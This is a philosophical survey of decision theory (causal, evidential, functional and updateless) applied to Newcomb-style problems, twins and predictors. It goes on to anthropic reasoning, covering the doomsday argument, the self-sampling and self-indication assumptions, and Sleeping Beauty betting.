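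A predictor can make any rule of choice look good by rewarding those who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They argue that Newcomb's problem isn't rigged in this way, because its predictor responds only to the act it expects and not to how the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer the causalist, who says that by the time the agent chooses, it is too late to become predictable in a different way.

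The causalist argues from dominance that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whatever is in the opaque one. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment sets out a related argument that some people find even more convincing. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whatever it contained. So she already knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, and it seems perverse not to do the same. An evidentialist can reply that knowing the contents would change the problem, since her act would no longer be evidence about them. The advice is also of little use to the deterministic program, because a version of it that knew what its copy does would already know what it would do itself.

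*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play that makes both theories look absurd. Professor Causey works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brains of people nearby. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them when they do, and gives them a slightly worse shock from a distance if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it after all, though nobody has ever heard the melody. Touching is better whatever the outlet has predicted, so Causey puts a finger in every outlet and gets a shock every time. Children, cats and first-year students walk past unharmed.

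Professor Evidentia is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor because she thinks it is best for the visitor. A week earlier, a reliable device predicted whether she would fire, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she would not. Firing is therefore strong evidence that the visitor will have had only one shock in total, and holding back is evidence of twenty. The visitor, who remembers last week, begs her not to fire and tries to tell her what happened. Evidentia covers her ears, because if she knew, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that and given the visitor the twenty shocks.

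The two professors face the same problem in different settings, so anyone who thinks both are irrational needs a decision rule that makes both choices wrong, and hardly any decision theorist has one. Elga suspects that our intuitions are mistaken in at least one of the cases, perhaps because we don't fully believe the set-up and keep imagining ordinary outlets and an ordinary smoke detector. Defenders of either theory therefore have to explain why the intuitions against their theory are mistaken. We are less likely to disbelieve the set-up in the case of the program and its copy, since running the same code twice is routine.

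### The adversarial offer

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist gets less than she might have, but she doesn't pay anything. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which she does. A seller offers her two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both of them think his prediction is 75% likely to be right, and she cannot choose at random.

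Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before he decides, that she predicted no purchase, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the chance is p₀ + p₁. The two chances add up to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

so at least one of them is one half or more. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him and costs $1, so under CDT he buys a box. But whichever box he buys, the seller had a 75% chance of foreseeing it and leaving it empty. On average he receives 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and loses a quarter. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller about what the box is worth. Under EDT he would have bought nothing.

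Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can now forecast his Tuesday purchase like any other event, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He is certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

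The seller can profit from any accuracy above the 50% she would get by guessing at random between the boxes, as long as she adjusts the prize. If she is right 60% of the time, for example, she can lower the prize from $3 to $2.25. The buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.125 or more, but receives $0.90 on average.

One causalist reply is that nobody could predict the buyer this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer might be a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT. Giving the buyer a coin to toss isn't enough to make him unpredictable, because under CDT he never strictly prefers tossing it to taking whichever box seems better. If he finds the boxes equally good, he may as well choose alphabetically. A seller who can see the buyer toss the coin can also empty both boxes when he does, which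 gives the buyer a causal reason not to toss it.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that the argument works only against a version of CDT that uses the buyer's beliefs from before he began to deliberate. In the version Schwarz prefers, an act must look best at the time of choice. A buyer who is about to take box 1 should think it is probably empty, and one who is about to take neither should think both are probably full. None of the three options is therefore ratifiable, so he should remain undecided. This works out well for him if the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end. For example, if he is equally likely to end up with either box and one of them holds $3, he gains $0.50 on average, which is more than the evidentialist gets. If the seller can foresee how it will end, he has no stable state to settle in. Schwarz thinks that not buying is intuitively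 better, but would understand someone who said that there is no rational advice to give here. Paying the 20 cents would then make sense for a buyer who expects that he would otherwise foolishly buy a box.

Schwarz's reply shows that a more careful form of CDT doesn't recommend the purchase, but it doesn't establish what a predictable program should do. The seller can read the program's code, including whatever ends its indecision, and in that case the theory may give no recommendation.

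### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still smokes in the smoking lesion case. They argue that the two problems differ even by causal standards. Before the prediction, an agent who follows causal decision theory would sign a binding promise to take one box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, but she would refuse to sign a promise not to smoke, because it would not change whether she has the lesion.

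Their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too. An FDT agent likewise assumes that if her decision were different, her twin's would be too, as would the decision in an accurate model of her. She therefore cooperates with the twin and takes one box, but she smokes, because a lesion does not compute her decision.

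MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show which correlations each theory keeps by adding the agent's decision rule to the causal graph. In simplified form, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

decision ← decision rule → prediction

decision → payoff ← prediction

Under EDT, the agent conditions on her decision. This preserves every correlation, so her decision is evidence about her decision rule and therefore about the prediction. Under CDT, she intervenes on the decision, which removes the causal arrow from the rule to the decision, so her decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. Under FDT, she intervenes on the rule itself, so the decision and the prediction change together.

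For twins, the result depends on what it means to change the decision rule. If two programs are compiled from the same source code, altering one compiled program leaves the other unchanged, but altering what the source code compiles to changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph logical-causal if it represents the second kind of change, and functional decision theory (FDT) requires such a graph.

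FDT also differs from the other two theories in how it treats observations. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind when she sees the million. She can see the contents, so her choice is no longer evidence about them, and she takes both boxes under either EDT or CDT. With a 99% accurate predictor, she can expect $11,000. If she could commit in advance to taking only the million whenever she sees it, she could expect $990,010. An FDT agent is updateless, meaning that it chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything and follows that policy even when its observations would favour a different act.

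MacDermott and colleagues treat these as two independent features of a decision theory, which gives six combinations:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
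| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An updateless causal decision theorist can get the million in Newcomb's problem, because her policy helps cause the prediction. She still defects against her twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because her policy does not physically cause his.

An updateless agent who can see both the million and the thousand leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she knows exactly what each option pays. The argument for doing so is that agents with this policy do better on average, but a causalist who rejected that argument in the original problem will reject it here too. It is also unclear how much of her knowledge the agent should set aside, and the answer can change what she does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a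 causalist who asks what she would have committed herself to at any later time will still take both boxes.

A more basic difficulty with FDT is that it requires an agent to know what would happen if a function had a different output, and there is no known method, even in principle, for learning this. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an agent can apply EDT using records of what similar agents did and what they received. To apply CDT, the agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts in a way that the predictor could not foresee. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute for FDT, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT mainly in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion.

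It is also hard to say when two things compute the same function. A full simulation of the agent computes the same function she does and a lesion does not, but a company that predicts her choice from her browsing history might or might not. Under FDT, her choice depends on whether the company does.

### When the past already determines the act

Kment's account uses both EDT and CDT, weighted according to the agent's beliefs about determinism. It starts from a case of Arif Ahmed's in which an agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she keeps it down.

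| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

She cannot affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so under the usual versions of CDT she should raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, while if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. The dominance argument relies on the $10 win and the $10 loss, neither of which can happen.

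Kment concludes that an agent should judge each option on the assumption that the facts her decision does not affect leave that option open. This leads to a weighted average of the two theories:

U(act) = w × (evidential value) + (1 − w) × (causal value).

Here w is the probability, given that the act is possible, that facts outside the agent's influence determine whether she performs it. She calculates the act's evidential value assuming that such facts do determine whether she performs it, and its causal value assuming that they don't.

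In Kment's example of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks beforehand that the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that nothing outside her influence determines her choice, one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. If she is certain that something does, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. Assuming that these values hold in between and that w is the same for both acts, she should take one box when

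w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000,

which is when w is above about 0.1%. So on Kment's account, she should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her choice is undetermined. A program that knows it is deterministic should always follow EDT, and so should cooperate with its copy.

The obvious objection is that the values change abruptly. If the past makes it 99.99% likely that she will act as she does, without guaranteeing it, the causal values still apply in full. The evidential values replace them only when she becomes certain of full determination. Kment replies that her relevant probabilities jump at the same point, because she assesses each act on the assumption that it is possible. This explains the jump, but the result is still awkward for software. A program that gets its random numbers from a fixed seed is deterministic, while one that gets them from physical noise may not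 be. If the noise hardly ever changes the output, a predictor will do about equally well against both programs, yet on Kment's account the right choice can differ between them. Kment also leaves other problems for CDT to later work, including Egan's psychopath button.

### An agent that may be in the simulation

Cooper and colleagues keep CDT and change what the agent believes about where it is. Suppose that the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, and that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated one or the real one. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

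0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This assumes that the simulated agent cares about how much the real one receives.

When a predictor is less accurate, the agent's chance of being a simulation depends on how it divides its confidence among the copies that might exist. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as one who tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs the simulation and acts on the result. The agent could therefore be the real one on heads, the real one on tails, or the simulated one on tails. If it divides its confidence equally between heads and tails, and then equally between the two possibilities on tails, its chance of being simulated is one quarter. If it gives all three possibilities equal weight, the chance is one third.

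With a million in the box, the agent should take one box either way, but the difference matters for smaller prizes. Suppose the large prize is $2,500 and the small one is still $1,000. An agent that commits in advance to taking one box expects $1,875, and one that commits to taking both expects $1,625. A CDT agent that sees a one-third chance that it is being simulated also favours one box, because it expects about $167 more from taking one than from taking both. If it puts that chance at one-quarter, it expects $125 more from taking both. Whether a CDT agent follows the best policy can therefore depend on how it counts its copies.

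This approach extends beyond literal simulations. In one example, a twin's chance of cooperating rises with the agent's along a particular curve. The agent can reproduce that curve exactly by supposing that the twin runs three simulations of the agent, follows the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. The twin makes two choices, so there are six simulated agents to one real one, and the agent should be 6/7 confident that it is simulated. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence is smooth enough, CDT combined with suitable beliefs of this kind allows the best policy, though it may also allow worse ones. They also show that when the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs always works.

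The idea is most convincing when the predictor runs the agent, as a developer does when testing a model, and harder to accept when the predictor only studies a file of notes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat anything that will act exactly as it does as a copy of itself. But an entry in a file has no experiences or beliefs, and an agent reading the rules of the game has good reason to think it is not one.

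### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge that EDT "manages the news", because FDT also recommends one box, for different reasons. They offer a case without a predictor. John's kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. If the coin landed heads, the light is green 90% of the time and red 10%. If it landed tails, those percentages are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

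Suppose there are 200 such prisoners, and the coin landed heads for 100 of them. If none of them pays, the heads group sees 20 red lights over the two rounds and the tails group sees 180, so 90% of the red lights are seen by people who will be tortured. If they all pay, the heads group sees 29 and the tails group sees 189, so the share falls to 86.7%. Under EDT, paying is therefore good news for John, and he pays if he would give more than a dollar or two to reduce the chance of torture by 3.3 percentage points. But 100 of the 200 are tortured in either case. Paying only increases the number of red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence that the person who sees it will be tortured.

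Under CDT and FDT, John keeps his money, since neither his act nor his decision function affects the coin. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the meaning of the red light depends on what John actually does in the other round, and no feeling he could notice would screen that off. EDT sometimes recommends paying to avoid information that would lead to a worse choice later, but John has no later choice that depends on what he learns. The taunt about wealth also works against EDT here, since payers are tortured as often as non-payers and have less money. Isaacs and Levinstein prefer this example to the earlier XOR blackmail example partly because it needs no exotic predictor.

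The argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On a minority view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, and paying then makes no difference to his probability of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this result by using a second coin flip to determine which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 86.7% figure then holds on all the main views. Isaacs and Levinstein also grant that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's verdict.

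This is a strong objection to ordinary EDT, but it doesn't show that a choice is never evidence about a copy. John is right that his choice is evidence of what he does in the other round. But his choice in that round affects only how often he sees red, not whether he is tortured, whereas a twin's choice affects how much money the player gets. An updateless evidentialist can take account of this difference. She would still cooperate with her twin, but she would not pay, because before any light flashes the chance of torture is 50% under either policy and paying only costs money.

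### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that an altruist who has to act before these disputes are settled should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. In their example, one box holds a dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, then under EDT the expected value of one-boxing is 9.9 lives and that of two-boxing is 1.1. One-boxing is therefore better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while two-boxing is better by one life under CDT. If she weights each difference by her confidence in the theory, she should take one box whenever she gives EDT more than about a 10% chance of being right.

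Suppose the universe contains many agents like her who face similar problems. Her choice is also evidence about how many lives they save, so the stakes under EDT grow with the number of agents, while the stakes under CDT remain at one life because she cannot affect what they do. If a thousand agents all choose as she does, the difference under EDT is 8,800 lives, and she should take one box even if she gives EDT only a 0.012% chance of being right. The argument also works for someone divided between CDT and FDT, since FDT responds to many of the same correlations.

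To compare the stakes, the agent needs a common scale for both theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is easier than comparing moral theories, because EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are. Their scale does not always favour EDT. If the agent has an evil twin who makes the same choice with half as much money and gives the proceeds to a cause that counteracts hers, the stakes are halved under EDT and unchanged under CDT.

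The claim that she should hedge between the theories at all is more doubtful. MacAskill and colleagues support it with a case in which the transparent box is empty. A causalist then loses nothing by taking only the other box, so even a little confidence in EDT seems enough reason to do so. They also imagine a book from the future that proves which theory is correct and costs $5. Buying it seems sensible when lives are at stake, but the money would be wasted if judged by either theory alone. They admit that hedging leads to a regress, since an agent who is unsure which decision theory is right should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on, but they assume that this has a solution.

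Hedging can also lead an agent to repeat the mistakes of the theory with the higher stakes. In John's case, paying costs a dollar or two under CDT. If torture is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, paying is worth about $33,000 under EDT, so hedging would have him pay for extra red lights even if he gives EDT only a one in ten thousand chance of being right.

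## If one choice settles how many people will ever live, is the choice evidence?

John's choice changed only how often people in his position see a red light, but some choices would change how many people ever live. On one view of how to reason about our own place among those people, an agent facing such a choice can predict her decision from little more than how early she was born.

### The doomsday argument

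The doomsday argument is an attempt to predict how long humanity will last from the number of people born so far. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) puts that number at about 60 billion and compares two hypotheses: that 200 billion people will ever live, and that 200 trillion will. Suppose that someone who has thought about wars, asteroids and other dangers gives the smaller total a 5% chance. If she is equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, her chance of being the 60-billionth person born is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Learning that she is the 60-billionth therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, from 5 : 95 to 5,000 : 95, and she should now think it 98% likely.

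The crucial premise is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says to reason as if you were a random member of all actual observers in some reference class. Bostrom supports it with simpler cases. If 100 prisoners are in separate cells, 90 of which are blue on the outside, each prisoner should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. In another case, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine fills cells 2 to 100 as well. On this reasoning, someone who learns that she was in cell 1 should be 99% sure that the coin landed tails. Cosmologists also seem to need something like SSA. In a big enough universe, every possible observation is made by someone, so we can test a theory of such a universe only by asking what share of observers would see what we see.

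The usual version of the argument has flaws that have nothing to do with SSA. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, points out that it allows only two possible totals, although there are many more large totals than small ones, and that it ignores most of what we know, such as that the population has been growing. Schwarz suggests a cleaner case, in which we have built a device that will destroy everyone if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. Before considering our birth rank, we should surely think the two equally likely. Under SSA, we should then be almost certain, given our early rank, that the digit is even.

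### Predicting one's own choice

Now replace the digit with a decision. An agent is about to choose between a future in which 100 billion people ever live and one in which 100 trillion do, and she is among the first 100 billion either way. She hasn't made up her mind, and thinks herself equally likely to choose either. Under SSA, her rank changes this to

P(small future | her rank) = (½ × 1/10¹¹) / (½ × 1/10¹¹ + ½ × 1/10¹⁴) ≈ 99.9%.

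If agents may predict their own choices, she should be almost certain that she will choose the small future. Even if she started out 99% confident of choosing the large one, she should end up 91% confident of choosing the small one. Cooper and colleagues note that this is peculiar to SSA. On many other views, once an agent knows exactly where she is, her existence gives her no further evidence about what anyone will do later.

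The effect is limited because her rank multiplies the odds by only 1,000. If her other evidence leaves a one-in-a-million chance that she will choose the small future, she should still be 99.9% sure of choosing the large one. An agent close to a firm decision often has evidence that strong. The prediction matters most while she is undecided, or when the outcome also depends on something she can't observe.

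### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom's best-known cases are of this second kind. Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. In "Serpent's Advice", a serpent tells them they can sleep together without worrying about pregnancy. Suppose a child would bring the total number of people who ever live to 2 billion. If Eve doesn't conceive, she and Adam are certain to be among the first two people, but if she does, their chance of being among the first two is one in a billion. If the ordinary risk of pregnancy is one half, under SSA it falls to about one in a billion.

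In "Lazy Adam", they can have a child whenever they like. Adam, who is tired of hunting, firmly intends to have one unless a wounded deer limps past the cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. If one comes, there will only ever be two people, and if none comes, there will be 2 billion. The odds of a deer are then

(1/10,000 × 1) : (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 100,000 : 1.

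Adam can stay in bed and be 99.999% sure that a deer will come to him. He could do this again on later mornings, but each extra deer requires about 10,000 times as many potential descendants. Bostrom calculates that Adam would have to be ready to create 10⁴⁰ descendants to get ten deer.

"Eve's Card Trick" applies the same method to the past. Adam has already shuffled a deck of cards, and Eve wants the top card to be the queen of spades. They resolve to have a child unless it is. This raises the odds that the card is the queen of spades from 1 to 51 to almost 20 million to 1 in favour. As in Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about something already settled, but here nobody has made a prediction.

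People might conceivably carry out the last case. In the year 2100 an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns of a series of possible gamma-ray bursts near Earth, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by a factor *m*. If *m* is 1,000, the odds against any one burst become 0.1 to 0.0009, so the chance that it won't happen rises from 10% to about 99%. The chance that none of ten such bursts will happen is then about 91%.

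John Leslie, who has also written at length on the doomsday argument, denies that Eve should feel safe. He thinks that SSA works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already effectively determined. If so, an undecided agent whose choice is still open need not accept the 99.9% prediction either. But this condition doesn't exclude Eve's card, which is already on top of the deck. Bostrom replies that we can ask what SSA would imply in a deterministic world.

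### Indication without causation

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues that Adam's intention would indicate a deer without causing one, as a falling barometer indicates rain, even though Adam seems able to summon deer by thinking. An onlooker outside the reference class would have no early birth rank to explain, and would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000. We can also be confident that if Adam had tried this, no deer would have come. Adam can't share our confidence, because he doesn't know that we will exist. If he did, he would be certain that no deer was coming, since we exist only if he had a child.

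This does show that SSA doesn't commit anyone to psychic powers. Adam's evidence supports a coincidence, but it doesn't follow that there would be one. Likewise, we might be able to set up the UN++ government and have reason to expect that the bursts would then fail, but we can't conclude that we have the power to stop them. Bostrom adds that under SSA we should think it astronomically unlikely that anyone will ever carry out the plan, because then either the bursts would fail against the odds or we would be among the very first of an enormous number of people.

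The reply is less successful as a defence of what Adam believes. Bostrom argues that any method of probabilistic reasoning will mislead people in unusual positions, and that Adam's mistake is no more the fault of SSA than the mistakes of the ten prisoners in red cells. But those prisoners couldn't tell that they were the exceptions, whereas Adam knows that he is one of the first two people. If we imagine 10,000 possible Edens in which Adam tries the trick, he goes hungry in 9,999 of them. A defender of SSA can answer that if all these Edens really existed together, SSA would no longer make the deer likely, because the total population would hardly depend on what happened in any one of them. This is true, but it means that Adam's confidence about a deer outside his cave should depend on whether other Edens contain people he will never meet. Bostrom finds the advice to Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive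 and prefers to modify SSA.

The distinction between indicating and causing doesn't settle what anyone should do either, since evidentialists never claimed that taking one box causes the million to be there. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) illustrates this with a boulder rolling towards a puppy. You are the only person in existence, and you have a button that would create a trillion more people. You resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. Even if the ordinary chance of a swerve is one in a million, under SSA the odds become about a million to one in favour. Carlsmith calls this "evidential telekinesis" and considers it a worse result than any strange opinion about cosmology. An agent who accepts both SSA and EDT would pay, say, $100 for access to the button, because she expects the puppy to live if she has it and to die if she doesn't. Under CDT she would keep her money, because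 her intentions don't affect whether the boulder swerves.

### Counting observers differently

The main rival to SSA is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as favouring hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the choice between the two futures, it cancels the effect of an early birth rank exactly:

| What the agent takes into account | Odds, small future : large future |
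|---|---|
| Her even odds at the start | 1 : 1 |
| That she exists | 1 : 1,000 |
| That she has this birth rank | 1 : 1 |

There are a thousand times as many people she could be in the large future, but the chance of having her rank among them is a thousand times smaller. Carlsmith prefers a more direct calculation, in which *n* is the number of observers in exactly her situation and *r* is the number in her reference class. SIA multiplies the prior probability of each future by *n*, and SSA multiplies it by *n*/*r*. One person has her rank in either future, so *n* is 1 in both and SIA changes nothing. SSA favors the small future by a factor of a thousand, because *r* is 10¹¹ there and 10¹⁴ in the large one. SIA also leaves Adam's prior probabilities unchanged, so under SIA he should expect to go hungry.

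SIA also has counterintuitive implications. In Bostrom's "Presumptuous Philosopher", physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one on which the universe holds a trillion observers and one on which it holds a trillion trillion. They are about to run a cheap experiment to test them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Carlsmith grants that this is a very bad result, but argues that SSA leads to conclusions that are at least as overconfident. If both theories put the Earth at the centre of the universe and the extra observers can all see that they live elsewhere, SSA overwhelmingly favours the smaller universe, while SIA favours neither theory.

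SIA can also produce a milder form of telekinesis. Suppose you set up a machine that, if the boulder swerves, will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room. You then enter a room just like theirs. Before going in, you should expect the puppy to die. Once inside, you should be almost sure that it has survived, because nearly all the people who could be having your experiences exist only if it has. An SIA agent therefore has no reason to seek out the machine, and she can foresee that using it will probably mislead her. SIA also breaks down altogether if the expected number of observers is infinite.

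It is also unclear why anyone's existence should count as evidence in this way. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, discusses the usual explanation, in which a world's inhabitants are drawn at random from a stock of possible people, so each possible person is more likely to exist if the world is larger. Even if we believed this, it wouldn't help with uncertainty about one's position within a single life. And if I can be sure that I exist before seeing any evidence, my existence can't support one theory over another. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* nevertheless argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

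### Narrower reference classes and known chances

Bostrom keeps SSA but tries to avoid the problem by narrowing the reference class. If the agent compares herself only with people who know that they were born early, the size of the later population no longer matters. This is suspiciously convenient unless there is an independent reason for drawing the line there. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that the same person can make two overlapping doomsday arguments, one about *Homo sapiens* and one about the whole genus *Homo*.

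Carlsmith objects more specifically that a reference class narrow enough to stop the doomsday argument also seems to prevent the kind of learning for which cosmologists needed SSA. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates a million people either way. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. If you find that your jacket is red, you should be nearly certain that the coin landed heads. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, everyone in it has a red jacket however the coin landed, so you learn nothing about the coin from seeing yours.

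Thomas starts from the idea that our confidence should normally match the chances we know. Bostrom allows an exception for people with unusual information about their place in the world. In his example, a scientist named Joe is alone in the universe and has built a device that will create 10,000 clones of him unless a quantum process comes up zero, which he knows has a 10% chance of happening. Under SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% sure of a zero. Thomas holds that people should match the known chances exactly when their evidence picks out a single position in each possible world. Joe's evidence does this, so on this view he should be 10% confident of a zero. Likewise, Adam should give the deer a probability of 1 in 10,000, and someone who knows her birth rank and that early extinction has a 50% chance should be 50% confident of it.

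Thomas's principle implies that somebody who didn't yet know her birth rank would have to be almost certain of a long future. Thomas accepts this, arguing that a person with no idea who or when she is would be in such a strange position that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it. A more serious limitation is that the principle applies directly only to known chances. Schwarz's digit has no obvious chance of being even, and an agent may not know her chance of choosing the small future. If she satisfies Stern's condition of Chance Transparency, which requires her to be certain of that chance, then by Thomas's principle she should use it to predict her choice and ignore the doomsday shift.

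### What Sleeping Beauty should pay

Whether SSA or SIA leads to better decisions depends on the decision theory, so comparing decisions alone can't settle the dispute between them. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday knowing that a fair coin will be tossed. She will wake only on Monday if it lands heads, but on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, as SSA recommends if the reference class is her own awakenings. "Thirders" follow SIA and say one third.

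Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines that each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On tails she will have this opportunity twice. On Sunday, the expected profit from a policy of buying at price *x* is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she wants her later selves to pay up to 67p. What they will actually pay depends on both their probabilities and their decision theory. Under CDT, Beauty considers only the coupon in front of her. Under EDT, she also takes her purchase as evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she buys the other coupon too.

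| Highest price she will pay | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 50p | 67p |
| Thirder | 67p | 80p |

An evidentialist halfer and a causalist thirder behave the same way, as Armstrong notes they generally do, so nobody could work out Beauty's beliefs from her bets alone. The other two combinations lead her into bad bets. If Beauty is a causalist halfer, she accepts a bet on Sunday that wins £16 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each awakening she accepts another that wins £11 on heads and loses £10 on tails. She ends up £4 poorer however the coin lands. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss although each looks favourable when she takes it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) credits the original version to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, and the observation that it works only against halfers who follow CDT to the philosopher Briggs. An evidentialist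 halfer refuses the bet on waking because she would expect to lose £20 in total on tails.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* points out that the two awakenings in effect play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Evidentialist thirders have the opposite weakness, because they count the second awakening twice, once in their probabilities and once in what they take their act to indicate. On waking, a Beauty who reasons this way would accept a bet that wins £10 on tails and loses £30 on heads. Counting £10 from each tails awakening, she values it at ⅔ × £20 − ⅓ × £30, or about £3.33. If she also took a bet on Sunday that wins £25 on heads and loses £24 on tails, she would lose £5 overall on heads and £4 on tails. This seems to give causalists a reason to be thirders and evidentialists a reason to be halfers.

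Conitzer (2015) shows in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that being a halfer does not always protect an evidentialist. In a version with coloured rooms, Beauty wakes twice however the coin lands. On tails, she wakes once in a white room and once in a black one. On heads, she wakes once in a grey room and once in a room that is equally likely to be white or black. If she sees white, halfers and thirders agree that tails has a probability of two thirds, because the number of awakenings no longer depends on the coin. Suppose she is offered the £10 and £30 bet only in white and black rooms. If accepting it in a white room is evidence that she would accept it in a black one, she again values it at £3.33, and with the same Sunday bet she again loses whatever happens.

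The argument depends on treating her choice as evidence about what she does in a different but symmetrical situation. An evidentialist could deny this, but it would be odd to think that her choices in two identical rooms are linked, but would not be if the rooms were painted differently. She could also choose her policy on Sunday and stick to it, as an updateless agent would. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for keeping EDT together with SIA or a broad form of SSA, despite apparent problems like this one.

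### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, Beauty picks the policy that is best overall, using only the ordinary chances, her preferences and the fact that her copies will decide as she does. She doesn't need to settle what to believe about the coin. The most she should pay depends on how she values the copies. If she adds up everyone's profit, the limit is 67p. If she cares about average profit per awakening, it is 50p, because the two purchases on tails count as one. So people who seem to disagree about probability may actually disagree about what to value.

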